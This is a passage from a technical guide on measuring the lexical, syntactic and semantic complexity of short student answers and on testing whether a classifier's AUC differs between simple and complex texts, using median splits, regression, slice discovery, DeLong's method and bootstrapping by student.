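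MTLD, MATTR and HD-D also depend on a setting that the researcher chooses, which is the cut-off ratio for MTLD, the window length for MATTR and the sample size for HD-D. Bestgen varied these settings and found that one text could score as more varied than another at one setting and less varied at a different one. A small window captures only repetitions that are close together, and a small HD-D sample gives more weight to common words than a large one does. The choice of setting seldom had much effect on the correlation between variety and essay quality, but it had more effect for speech. In the interviews, MATTR's correlation with speaking scores was 0.26 with the usual 50-word window and 0.50 with an 11-word window, which Kyle and colleagues picked because it worked best on those data.

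None of these studies used pieces shorter than 50 words, but students' answers often have only a few dozen. The standard versions of MATTR and HD-D need at least 50 and 42 words, respectively. Some programs return a plain TTR for anything shorter than the window, so the score again depends on text length. MTLD can score shorter texts, but usually only by extrapolation. The interviews had an average MTLD of 39, so a typical segment was longer than the whole of answer A. Answer A never completes a segment, and its score of 51 comes entirely from the formula for leftover words. One more repeated word would lower it to 41. Answer B scores 36, but avoiding one of its two repetitions would double that to 72, and avoiding both would make the score undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Maas is just as sensitive, since avoiding one repetition in answer B would halve its value from 0.017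 to 0.008.

Human readers mix variety with length when they judge lexical diversity, while the indices try to separate the two. Kyle, Crossley and Jarvis (2021), in *Assessing the Validity of Lexical Diversity Indices Using Direct Judgements*, found that abundance, the number of different words, best predicted people's ratings of lexical diversity, followed by total text length and then variety. A length-corrected index may therefore rank the richness of writers' vocabularies differently than a teacher would, without either being wrong.

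### Sentence structure

The most common measure of syntactic complexity is the average number of words per sentence. It is easy to calculate but does not distinguish a sentence with clauses nested inside each other from a string of simple statements joined by "and". Answer A is one sentence of 27 words, yet a child could follow it. Another measure is the average number of words per clause, where a clause is a group of words built around one verb that shows tense. Answer A has five such verbs and averages 5.4 words per clause, while Answer B has two and averages 8 because it packs its information into phrases such as "subtracting the added five from both sides of the equation".

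Subordination measures count the clauses that depend on another clause, such as "because it was added on", and divide by the total number of clauses or sentences. Text with more subordination is usually considered more complex. Biber, Gray and Poonpon questioned this in 2011 after comparing conversation with research articles. Many kinds of subordinate clause were more common in conversation, while academic writers relied on long noun phrases. A high subordination score may therefore indicate a conversational answer as easily as a sophisticated one.

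Two further measures reflect the demands on a reader's memory. One is the number of words before the main verb, since the reader has to hold these in mind until the verb arrives. The other is dependency distance. In a grammatical analysis, every word except the main verb depends on another word, as "the" depends on "plan" in "the plan". The distance is the difference between their positions in the sentence, and the measure is the average over all such pairs:

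| Sentence | Words | Words before main verb | Average dependency distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan that the student wrote works. | 7 | 6 | 2.5 |
| The student wrote a plan and it works. | 8 | 2 | 1.9 |

The first sentence is shorter but more complex by both memory measures, because "plan" is five words from its verb, "works", and a clause separates them.

Coh-Metrix, a program developed at the University of Memphis to analyse texts for school readers, combines several such features into a score for syntactic simplicity. Its developers statistically analysed more than 37,000 passages from school and college reading material and found groups of features that tended to vary together. One group consisted of short sentences, few words before the main verb and similar structures from one sentence to the next. Unlike most syntactic measures, the score rises as syntax gets simpler, so a developer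 who sorts texts by it needs to reverse the scale. The score is also relative to published passages, and almost any short student answer is unusual compared with those.

All these measures except sentence length require a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of each sentence, and most parsers are trained on edited text. Measuring sentence length still requires a program to find where sentences end, and students often leave out full stops. Adding one before "and that" and another before "and then" in answer A would cut its average sentence length from 27 words to 9 without changing any words. Missing punctuation also creates long dependencies between clauses that have little to do with each other.

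Other errors are harder to predict. "The answer wrong" has no main verb, so the words before the main verb can't be counted. Writing "there" for "their" may lead the parser to look for a clause that doesn't exist, and an equation in the middle of a sentence can break the analysis on both sides of it. These errors are probably most common in the writing of younger students and language learners, so the complexity scores are least reliable for many of the students a robustness test is meant to protect. One partial remedy is to divide the text into T-units, each a main clause with everything that depends on it. Kellogg Hunt used them in the 1960s to study children's writing without relying on the children's full stops. A developer can also correct the punctuation in a sample of answers by hand and check how many of them change places in the ranking.

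### Ideas and the links between them

Semantic complexity is the hardest of the three to measure because an idea's difficulty depends on what the reader already knows. Most programs measure something easier instead, usually cohesion, which is the degree to which a text marks the links between its ideas.

Graesser, McNamara and Kulikowich (2011) introduced the Coh-Metrix deep cohesion score, which they describe as the extent to which a text contains causal and intentional connectives, such as "because" and "in order to", where it has causal and logical relationships to express. If a text describes many causes but has few connectives, the reader must infer how the events are related. A high score means that the text states these relationships explicitly. It doesn't mean that the ideas are deep or that the stated relationships are correct, since a "because" counts even when the reason given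 is wrong.

Another approach measures how much neighbouring sentences overlap in meaning. A program turns each sentence into an embedding and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of neighbours:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two lists of numbers. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. High overlap usually makes a text easier to follow, but a student who writes the same sentence twice gets a perfect score. The measure also responds to topic more than to logic, so "the answer is four" and "the answer is not four" come out as close neighbours. Answer A has only one sentence and gets no score at all. When the classifier itself works from embeddings, there is a further difficulty: if both use the same embedding model, the complexity measure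 is not independent of the classifier it is supposed to test.

Idea density is the number of propositions, or basic statements, per word. "I quickly checked the second answer" contains three propositions in six words (I checked the answer, I did it quickly, and the answer was the second one), so its idea density is 0.5. Programs estimate the number of propositions by counting verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, so mistakes in labeling the parts of speech carry over into the estimate. Kintsch and Keenan showed in 1973 that people took longer to read sentences with more propositions, even when the number of words was about the same. But the measure gives every proposition equal weight, however hard it is to understand. "Mass curves spacetime" has one proposition in three words, so its density is lower than that of the sentence about checking an answer.

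Researchers disagree about whether cohesion measures semantic complexity, and the case against it comes from research on reading. In 1996, McNamara and colleagues gave students versions of a biology text that differed in cohesion. Students who knew little about the subject understood the more cohesive version better. Those who knew more did better on some questions testing deeper understanding after reading the less cohesive version, apparently because they had to work out the links between ideas themselves. On this evidence, high cohesion makes a text easier for many readers, so it should count as a sign of simplicity.

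Connectives could count towards a text's complexity because they may be a sign of more advanced reasoning. A student who writes "because" is expressing a relationship between two ideas that a student who only lists steps may not have seen. However, the evidence for this in students' essays is weak. McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010) compared essays with high and low marks and found that none of the 26 Coh-Metrix cohesion measures they used distinguished the two groups. The number of words before the main verb, lexical diversity (measured by MTLD) and word frequency did.

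The reading research is more convincing on how hard a text is to follow, and by its definition high deep cohesion means lower semantic complexity. But a marked link could help a classifier for a much simpler reason than it helps a human reader, such as "because" being common in the positive training examples. Reporting a result as "AUC on answers with few causal connectives" is clearer than reporting it as "AUC on semantically complex answers", since the first description is true whichever side of the dispute is right.

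### Readability formulas and perplexity

Some measures mix the levels. Rudolf Flesch published the best-known readability formula in 1948:

$$\text{Reading ease} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The Flesch Reading Ease score uses sentence length to approximate syntactic complexity and syllables per word to approximate vocabulary difficulty, since long words tend to be rare. A high score means the text is easy to read. The related Flesch-Kincaid formula uses the same two measures to estimate a US school grade, so a high score means the text is hard to read.

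The reading ease formula combines sentence length and word length, so one can offset the other. Answer A has one long sentence of short words (averaging 1.11 syllables) and scores 85, while answer B has short sentences of longer words (averaging 1.38 syllables) and scores 82. Splitting answer A with two extra full stops would raise its score to 104. If a classifier did badly on texts with low reading ease, a developer could not tell whether the long sentences or the long words were the problem.

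Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads from left to right and gives a probability to each token, which here means a word or part of a word, based on those before it. Perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Higher means more surprising.

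Perplexity is attractive as a single measure of complexity because it rises with rare words, unusual constructions and unexpected ideas, but it also rises with spelling mistakes, grammatical errors and mathematical notation. A clumsy simple sentence can have higher perplexity than a polished complex one, and a famous passage may have low perplexity just because it appeared many times in the model's training data. Perplexity also depends on which model calculates it and what text comes before, including whether the input contains the question. In an answer of 20 words, the first few are hard to predict because they have little context, and they contribute a large part of the average.

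### Very short answers

Measures that divide a feature's count by the number of words are unreliable for short texts. *Text length and short texts* (Liimatta, 2024) gives the example of a five-word message with one first-person pronoun. Its rate is 200 per 1,000 words, but a 1,000-word text with 200 such pronouns would be very strange. Answer A contains one "because", which gives it a rate of 37 causal connectives per 1,000 words. Without that clause, its rate would be 0. Dividing answers of this length into "high" and "low" cohesion often separates those with one connective from those with none.

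Liimatta reviews several remedies, and each has a drawback in a classifier test. Leaving out all texts below a certain length removes the unreliable scores, but it also excludes the students who write least. Combining short texts into longer ones works for describing a genre but not for testing a classifier, because each answer has its own label and its own classifier score. Cutting longer texts to the length of the shortest makes the counts comparable, but it discards most of the evidence when the shortest text is very short.

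A more promising method is to compare each text only with others of the same length. A program replaces each count, such as the number of connectives, with the percentage of same-length texts that have a lower count. An answer with a high percentage has many connectives for its length. Liimatta developed this method for Reddit posts, where there are enough texts of every length. A smaller test set would have to group texts of similar length, such as those with 20 to 29 words.

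Liimatta's earlier studies of Reddit found that short comments were more casual and personal, while long ones contained more features typical of informative, edited writing. The biggest differences were among the very shortest comments. Because length and style change together, length could also explain any gap in a classifier's accuracy between simple and complex texts. A developer who records the word count next to every complexity score can check for this later.

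### The two answers scored

The measures disagree, as follows, about whether answer A or answer B is more complex. The last column uses the usual interpretation of each measure. A text with few connectives counts as complex because the reader has to infer the links.

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | More complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.85 | 0.88 | B |
| Maas (natural logarithms) | 0.015 | 0.017 | A |
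| HD-D (samples of 16 words) | 0.91 | 0.88 | A |
| MTLD | 51 | 36 | A |
| Syllables per word | 1.11 | 1.38 | B |
| Words per sentence | 27 | 8 | A |
| Words per clause | 5.4 | 8 | B |
| Words before main verb | 1 | 6 | B |
| Causal connectives per 1,000 words | 37 | 0 | B |
| Flesch reading ease | 85 | 82 | B, barely |

The measures disagree within each level as well as between levels. Answer A is more varied on three of the four measures of variety, but the margins are so small that one repeated word could reverse them. The syntactic measures show much larger differences between the answers and still conflict, because answer A's sentences are long and loosely joined while answer B's are short and dense. If a detector did badly on answers like B, dividing the answers by words per sentence would show a weakness on simple writing, while dividing them by words before the main verb would show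 a weakness on complex writing.

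## Dividing the test texts into groups by complexity

AUC is calculated over a set of texts, so to test whether it depends on complexity, developers usually divide the texts into groups by complexity score and calculate an AUC for each group. The result can change depending on where they divide the scores and which texts and scores they include.

### The median split

The simplest division is a median split, which puts the lower-scoring half of the texts in one group and the higher-scoring half in the other. Zhang divided students' texts this way for all three dimensions of complexity. A median split requires no judgement about what counts as complex, and it produces groups of similar size.

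The weakness of splitting the texts at the median is that it ignores how far apart they are. Suppose that ten answers of 100 words each contain 72, 55, 55, 54, 54, 52, 52, 51, 51 and 28 different words. The median is 53, so the answers with 54 different words go into the varied group and those with 52 go into the repetitive group, although their Maas values are 0.029 and 0.031 and no teacher would notice the difference. The answer with 28 different words (Maas 0.060) also goes into the repetitive group. If a classifier fails only on writing as repetitive as that, the group's results will understate the failure because the other four answers are ordinary.

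Rounding can make the groups more uneven. To two decimal places, eight of the ten answers have a Maas value of 0.03. Zhang put texts equal to the median in the lower group, and applying that rule to the rounded values would put nine of the ten answers there. The Maas values of Zhang's own texts were also bunched together. Their median and standard deviation were both 0.03, but much of that spread could come from a single text at 0.34.

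Splitting the texts at the median discards information even when the complexity scores are not bunched together. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about a fifth of the texts lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the median. If the outcome also changes linearly with complexity, the two groups explain only 64% (2/π) as much of its variation as the original scores do.

The loss can be much larger when the relationship is curved. Morera, Dane'el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, studied how accurately 612 people read nutrition labels. Health literacy explained 8.8% of the variation in accuracy, but only 2.0% after the researchers split people into "low" and "high" groups. Accuracy rose with health literacy up to a score of about six out of nine, then fell. The cut was between six and seven, near the top of the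 curve, so it separated people whose accuracy differed little.

Splitting can also exaggerate a relationship by chance. Morera and colleagues cite simulations in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, by MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues. With a true correlation of 0.10 and samples of 300, splitting increased the observed correlation more than 28% of the time.

### Quartiles, fixed bands and extremes

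Two groups cannot show a curved relationship between complexity and AUC. If a classifier does badly on both very simple and very complex texts, the two halves may have the same AUC. Altman (1991) reports in *Categorising continuous variables* that many statisticians prefer three or more groups for this reason. However, using more groups leaves fewer texts in each. With 200 texts and a positive rate of 10%, a quartile has about five positives, and moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the quartile's AUC by 0.20.

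The outer quartiles can still contain very different cases. *Against quantiles* (Bennette and Vickers, 2012) gives the example of a blood marker for prostate cancer whose top quartile ran from about 5 to 100 ng/ml. The average risk in that quartile was 30%, but it was 22% for men just above the cut and 54% for the 5% of men with the highest levels. Complexity scores often have a similar long tail, because a few students write one very long sentence without a full stop.

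Medians and quartiles also depend on the dataset. Bennette and Vickers compare two studies of colon cancer surgery that define the "lowest quartile" of hospitals differently. The cutoff was at most 57 operations in six years in one study and fewer than 61 in three years in the other, about twice as many per year. Similarly, an MTLD of 50 is well above the average of 39 in the interviews with Japanese learners of English, but about one standard deviation below the average of 66 in a collection of anthropologists' descriptions of rituals. With a median split, the same text would probably count as "high" in the first dataset and "low" in the second. Two studies that both report worse performance on "complex" texts may therefore have tested quite different writing.

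Fixed bands avoid this problem by using the same cut-points everywhere. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) used four bands of Flesch reading ease: easy (80 or above), medium (60 to 80), difficult (30 to 60) and very difficult (below 30). However, a dataset may have too few texts in some bands. The researchers left one collection of tweets out of their complexity test because most of it was easy or medium. Students' answers could easily have the same problem. Answers A and B in the previous section score 85 and 82, so both are "easy" despite their different syntax.

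A developer can also compare only the extremes, such as the top and bottom quarters. Suppose that complexity is normally distributed and the AUC falls by about 0.04 for each standard deviation increase in complexity. The two halves of the test set would then differ by about 0.06 and the outer quarters by about 0.10. The larger gap is easier to detect, even with half as many texts. But Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, warn that this gain in statistical power has drawbacks that researchers often overlook. One is that the gap looks larger than the difference most students would experience. When answers are short, the texts whose complexity the program measured least accurately may also end up in the outer quarters.

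### Using the whole range

The alternative is to keep the complexity scores as they are and fit a curve. Bennette and Vickers did this for the blood marker with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The quartile averages missed the true risk by more than 5% for nearly a third of the men, while the spline did so for about one in 15. *GH-ESD* (2025) takes a similar approach to image models, replacing group membership with a test of whether errors increase steadily as a feature gets stronger.

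For error rates, the regression is straightforward, because each text is either right or wrong at a given threshold. The AUC takes an extra step. One option is to sort the texts by complexity, calculate the AUC for texts 1 to 100, then for texts 11 to 110, and so on, and plot the results. Another is to model the classifier's scores:

$$s = b_0 + b_1 y + b_2 c + b_3\,yc + \text{error}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $y$ is the label (1 or 0), and $c$ is the text's complexity in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient $b_2$ describes how much complexity raises or lowers all scores, which does not affect the AUC among equally complex texts. The coefficient $b_3$ describes whether positives and negatives move closer together as complexity rises. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the AUC at complexity $c$ is

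$$\text{AUC}(c) = \Phi\left(\frac{b_1 + b_3 c}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $b_1 = 1.2$, $b_3 = -0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the AUC is 0.86 for texts one standard deviation simpler than average, 0.80 for average texts and 0.74 for texts one standard deviation more complex. The model uses every text and can also include word count. But it assumes a straight-line relationship and normal errors, so the developer should check it against the plot of overlapping windows.

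Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) used regression in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*. They asked seven language models to label 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures for features such as dancing or fasting. For each text, they calculated F1, which combines the true positive rate with precision (the share of flagged features that are present) on a scale from 0 to 1. They then regressed F1 on text length, lexical diversity (MTLD) and the Gunning Fog index, a readability formula that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. Because all the models labelled the same texts, the regression included a separate baseline for each text.

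Longer texts had lower F1 scores, but neither readability nor lexical diversity made a significant difference. The texts varied enough for an effect to appear, with Gunning Fog values from 6 to 20 and MTLD from 23 to 135. The result does not rule out an effect of syntax, because Gunning Fog combines sentence length with word length. The models also did poorly overall (the best average F1 was 0.41), and published ethnography contains little writing like a twelve-year-old's.

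The researchers learned more by analyzing present and absent features separately. An increase of one standard deviation in (log) length raised the odds of detecting a present feature by 8% but cut the odds of correctly rejecting an absent one by 42%. The models were therefore more likely to answer "present" on longer texts, and most of the additional "present" answers were wrong. F1 alone would not have revealed this. This is also a reason to include word count in any regression on complexity.

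### Decisions that change the result

A developer should fix the cut-points before looking at the classifier's errors, because the choice of cut-points can change the result. *Dichotomization* describes a dataset in which the odds ratio between high body mass index and high cholesterol (1 means no association) ranged from 1.1 to 1.9 depending on where "high" began. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a split at the median or another percentile chosen in advance introduces no bias. Bias arises when researchers try several cut-points and keep the one with the most significant result. Looking at the complexity scores themselves is harmless. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, set each cut-point at the median of one half of their data without using the model's errors, then applied it unchanged to the other half.

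The developer can divide either the texts or the students who wrote them. Zhang's 182 texts came from 79 students, so many of the students wrote more than one. If the developer divides the texts, one student's work can end up in both groups, and the test compares kinds of writing. A comparison between kinds of writers is closer to what a school worried about fairness needs to know, and the developer can make one by dividing the students by the average complexity of their texts. With either method, 20 positives from four students are weaker evidence than 20 from 20 students. If the students answered different questions, the developer can split at the median for each question, so that the complex group does not consist mainly of answers to the hardest question.

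Only texts held out from training should count, because a network may memorise its training texts and rank them almost perfectly at every level of complexity, which would hide a real gap between simple and complex texts. When data are scarce, developers use cross-validation. They divide the texts into, say, ten parts (folds), train ten models, and use each model to score the fold left out of its training. Zhang kept each student's texts together in one fold.

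After cross-validation, a developer can calculate the AUC in each fold and average the results, or pool the scores from all folds and calculate one AUC. The two methods can give different results. Suppose one fold has a positive with a score of 0.9 and a negative with 0.7, while another has a positive with 0.5 and a negative with 0.3. The AUC is 1 in each fold, so the average is 1. If the developer pools the four scores, the positive with 0.5 falls below the negative with 0.7, and the AUC is 0.75. The pooled AUC is lower because the two models use different scales, although each ranked the texts in its own fold correctly.

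Averaging AUCs over folds has a different problem in small groups, where a fold may have no positive texts and therefore no defined AUC. If Zhang's texts are split into ten folds of about 18, a group containing half the texts has about nine per fold. At a positive rate of 10%, there is a 39% chance that all nine are negative. A reasonable compromise is to count only pairs from the same fold and add up the counts over all the folds. The developer should use the same method for the groups and for the whole test set.

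### Crossing the dimensions

Texts with long sentences often have rarer words as well. If a classifier does worse on both "syntactically complex" and "lexically complex" texts, the two gaps may be one gap measured twice. Crossing the dimensions can separate them, because it allows the developer to compare texts with long and short sentences among those with common words, and again among those with rare words. But the cells empty quickly. For 200 texts with a positive rate of 20%, the averages are:

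| Division | Cells | Texts per cell | Positives per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, halves | 2 | 100 | 20 |
| Two dimensions, halves | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| Three dimensions, halves | 8 | 25 | 5 |
| Three dimensions, thirds | 27 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Three dimensions, quartiles | 64 | 3 | 0.6 |

The cells also contain unequal numbers of texts. If two normally distributed measures have a correlation of 0.6, crossing their median splits puts about 70 of the 200 texts in the cell where both are high and about 70 in the cell where both are low. Only about 30 fall in each mixed cell, such as long sentences with common words, and the mixed cells are the ones needed to distinguish between the two explanations.

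Crossed splits also do not fully separate the measures. Among texts with above-median sentence length, those with rarer words will tend to have longer sentences, so an effect of sentence length can still look like an effect of vocabulary. Morera and colleagues note that splitting two correlated variables can create significant effects that a regression on the original scores does not find. With a few hundred texts, a regression that includes all three measures and word count usually separates their effects better than an eight-cell table.

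### Searching for weak groups automatically

Slice discovery programs search for groups of texts on which a classifier performs poorly, so researchers do not need to suspect beforehand that complexity matters, as they do with the methods above. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) introduced an early one, Slice Finder, in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. It groups texts by their recorded features, dividing numerical features into ranges. It first tests groups defined by one condition, such as "long sentences". It reports a group if the model's average loss (a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions) is higher there than in the rest of the data, and the difference is both statistically significant and large relative to the spread of the losses. If a group does not qualify, Slice Finder adds another condition, such as "few connectives", and tests the smaller group.

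Slice Finder prioritizes large groups with few conditions because people can understand them and small groups are noisy. A model that predicted income from census data had a loss of 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates. A developer could give the program a table of complexity scores, topics and ages. But a group can have a high average loss just because the classifier's scores for it are all too high, so the developer would still have to check whether the group's AUC is low.

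Other programs find weak groups without a table of features. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turned each input into an embedding, clustered the embeddings together with the true labels and the model's predictions, and described each cluster in words. In 1,235 tests with a known weak group, Domino found the group 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than earlier methods. The tests used images and medical time series. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that researchers have applied such methods mainly to images. *AIA²* (2026) describes a version for text that clusters embeddings and predictions together. Because text embeddings reflect topic more than style, these clusters may well miss a weakness related to sentence structure.

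*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for a group of texts with a person's help. The program picks a text, asks the person whether it belongs to the suspected group, and uses the answer to decide what to ask next. In a test on online comments labelled for toxicity, it learned to recognise comments that readers disagreed with at 85.8% accuracy, using 250 of a possible 12,504 labels. Groups that share vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than groups defined by readers' reactions. Texts with nested clauses share no vocabulary, so they would probably be among the harder groups to learn. People had already defined the groups used in the experiment, so it tested how few labels the program needs to learn a known group, not whether it can find a new one.

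A search through hundreds of groups will find some on which the classifier looks weak by chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that use one language model to search for patterns in another model's behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Testing each proposed pattern on new queries, with a correction for the number of proposals, reduced the share of false patterns to about 10%, but the searches then found 36% fewer true patterns.

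Repantis and colleagues saw the same problem in a language model's answers to questions about long documents. In the half of the data used for the search, the error rate differed by 36 percentage points between texts with many names and similar phrases and texts with few, but the difference was only 5 points in the other half. Fresh data can also fail to confirm a real weakness. In simulations with 150 examples, their procedure confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, and the difference had to reach about 37 points to be confirmed 80% of the time.

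The main result of a complexity test should come from groups defined in advance, because they involve few comparisons and other researchers can apply the same definitions to new texts. An automatic search for groups is a useful addition when there are enough texts to set some aside for checking the groups it finds.

### A procedure

1. Choose one measure for each dimension of complexity, and record the word count, the student and the question for every text.
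2. Score each text with a model that was trained on neither that text nor any other text by the same student.
3. Plot the complexity scores before looking at the classifier's errors. If most of them are bunched together, expect a median split to reveal little.
4. Write down the cut-points and the rule for ties. Use the median unless there are established bands that the texts fill.
5. Calculate the AUC in each group and the cross-group AUCs, treating folds the same way throughout. Report the cut-point itself and the numbers of students, positives and negatives in each group.
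6. Fit a curve or regression over the whole range, with word count included, and see whether it agrees with the split.
7. Cross two dimensions only if every cell has a minimum number of positives and negatives, chosen in advance.
8. To search for other weak groups, use the texts of half the students and test whatever turns up on the other half.

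## When a gap is larger than chance would produce

Even if a classifier works equally well on simple and complex writing, its measured AUC will almost never be the same in both groups. A group's true AUC is the one that an unlimited supply of similar texts would give. The test set is only a sample of these, so by chance one group may contain a few unusually clear positives and the other a few confusing negatives. If each group has 91 texts, 30 of them positive, and a true AUC of 0.80, the two measured AUCs will differ by more than 0.05 about half the time.

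### The standard error of an AUC

The standard error describes how much a measured AUC typically varies from one sample of texts to another. Hanley and McNeil gave this formula for it:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_+ n_-}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the AUC, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. $Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both score higher than one randomly chosen negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one randomly chosen positive scores higher than both of two randomly chosen negatives. The formula includes them because the positive-negative pairs used to compute an AUC are not independent, since one badly scored positive scores below many negatives.

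A program can count $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the data, but Hanley and McNeil showed that the AUC alone gives a good approximation:

$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta} \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

For an AUC of 0.80, these are 0.667 and 0.711. With 30 positives and 61 negatives, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 29 \times 0.0267 + 60 \times 0.0711}{30 \times 61}} = 0.053$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value, here from 0.70 to 0.90. If researchers repeated the test many times with new texts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true AUC. If 9 of the 91 texts were positive instead of 30, the standard error would be 0.091 and the interval would be much wider.

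When the two groups contain unrelated texts, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.85 on 91 simple texts and 0.75 on 91 complex ones, with 30 positives in each group. The standard errors of the two AUCs are 0.047 and 0.058, so the gap has a standard error of 0.075 and a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.25. The gap is 1.34 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.18, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If there were no true gap, chance would produce one at least this large, in either direction, 18% of the time. These data are compatible with a detector that works equally well on both kinds of writing and with one that does far worse on complex writing.

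The two groups' intervals can overlap even when the gap is statistically significant, so checking for overlap can't replace this calculation. With four times as many texts and the same AUCs, the intervals would be 0.80 to 0.90 and 0.69 to 0.81. They overlap slightly, but the p-value for the gap would be 0.007.

### DeLong's method

Hanley and McNeil's approximation assumes a particular shape for the distributions of scores. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, avoided that assumption by estimating the variance (the square of the standard error) directly from the scores. The seven texts in the first section, with an AUC of 0.875, can show the steps:

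1. For each positive, find the share of negatives that score lower, counting a tie as half. The shares are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.625 for D.
2. For each negative, find the share of positives that score higher. The shares are 0.667 for C, 0.833 for E, and 1 for F and G.
3. Calculate the variance of each set of shares, divide it by the number of texts in the set, and add the results: 0.0469/3 + 0.0255/4 = 0.0220.
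4. Take the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.148.

The usual interval would run from 0.58 to 1.17, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Schalk and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*, avoid this by calculating the interval for the logit of the AUC, $\ln(\theta/(1-\theta))$, and converting the ends back. For the seven texts, that gives 0.33 to 0.99, so a detector with a measured AUC of 0.875 could be worse than guessing.

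*An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) shows that DeLong's variance estimate can be too high or too low in small samples. By the paper's formula, the estimate is at most about 3% too high with 30 positives, 61 negatives and an AUC of 0.80, which is too little to matter.

To compare two groups, a developer applies the method to each group and adds the variances. *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out this test for independent samples. When comparing two detectors on the same texts, the developer also subtracts twice the covariance, which measures how much the two estimates vary together, because a confusing text tends to lower both AUCs.

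### The bootstrap and the permutation test

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling from the test set:

1. Draw texts at random from the simple group until there are as many as it originally contained, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some texts will appear several times and others not at all. Do the same for the complex group.
2. Calculate the AUC in each new group and the gap between them.
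3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps as the confidence interval.

Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, describe a widely applicable program for such tests. By default it draws 2,000 new samples, choosing positives and negatives separately so that each sample has the original number of both. In the developers' experience, 2,000 samples settle only the first significant digit of an interval's endpoints, and 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second.

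A permutation test instead estimates how large a gap chance would produce if complexity made no difference. The developer shuffles the labels "simple" and "complex" among the texts, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Shuffling separately among positives and among negatives keeps the share of positives in each group unchanged.

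However, shuffling treats the groups as interchangeable in every respect, not just in their AUCs. If a detector gives all complex texts higher scores, each shuffled group mixes high-scoring and low-scoring texts and no longer resembles either real group. The p-value can then be misleading even when the two true AUCs are equal. For this reason, Venkatraman's test, which Robin and colleagues include in their program, shuffles ranks instead of raw scores.

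All these methods measure only the chance variation from choosing the test texts, not the variation from training. A network retrained from a different random starting point would score the same texts somewhat differently.

### Several texts from one student

If every student handed in the same answer three times, the test set would triple in size and the calculated standard error would fall by about 42%, but the developer would have learned nothing. Students don't repeat themselves exactly, but one student's texts share habits of wording that may confuse a detector every time. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* points out that the methods of Hanley and McNeil and of DeLong and colleagues are appropriate only for independent observations. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which concerns virus tests on pigs, likewise warns that ordinary bootstrap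 intervals may contain the true AUC less often than they should when each animal is tested repeatedly.

The remedy is to draw students instead of texts. For a set like Zhang's, with 182 texts from 79 students, each bootstrap sample would consist of 79 students drawn with replacement, along with all their texts. A student drawn twice contributes all their texts twice. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* does the same with medical scans, drawing patients and keeping all the observations from each. The paper does this because a new study would involve new patients, not new abnormalities in the same patients.

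Resampling students also solves a problem with the formula for the gap. If one student wrote both simple and complex texts, the two groups' AUCs are not independent, so adding their variances is not quite right. The bootstrap accounts for this dependence automatically. Obuchowski's extension of DeLong's method to clustered data can also handle it. In a permutation test that compares kinds of students, the developer should shuffle the group labels among students so that all of a student's texts move together.

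For a simple average, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of texts per student and $\rho$ is the correlation between texts by the same student. With 2.3 texts per student and a correlation of 0.5, it would be nearly 30% larger. This is only a rough guide for an AUC, because the errors partly cancel if a student's positives and negatives all score unusually high.

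### How far equal groups drift apart

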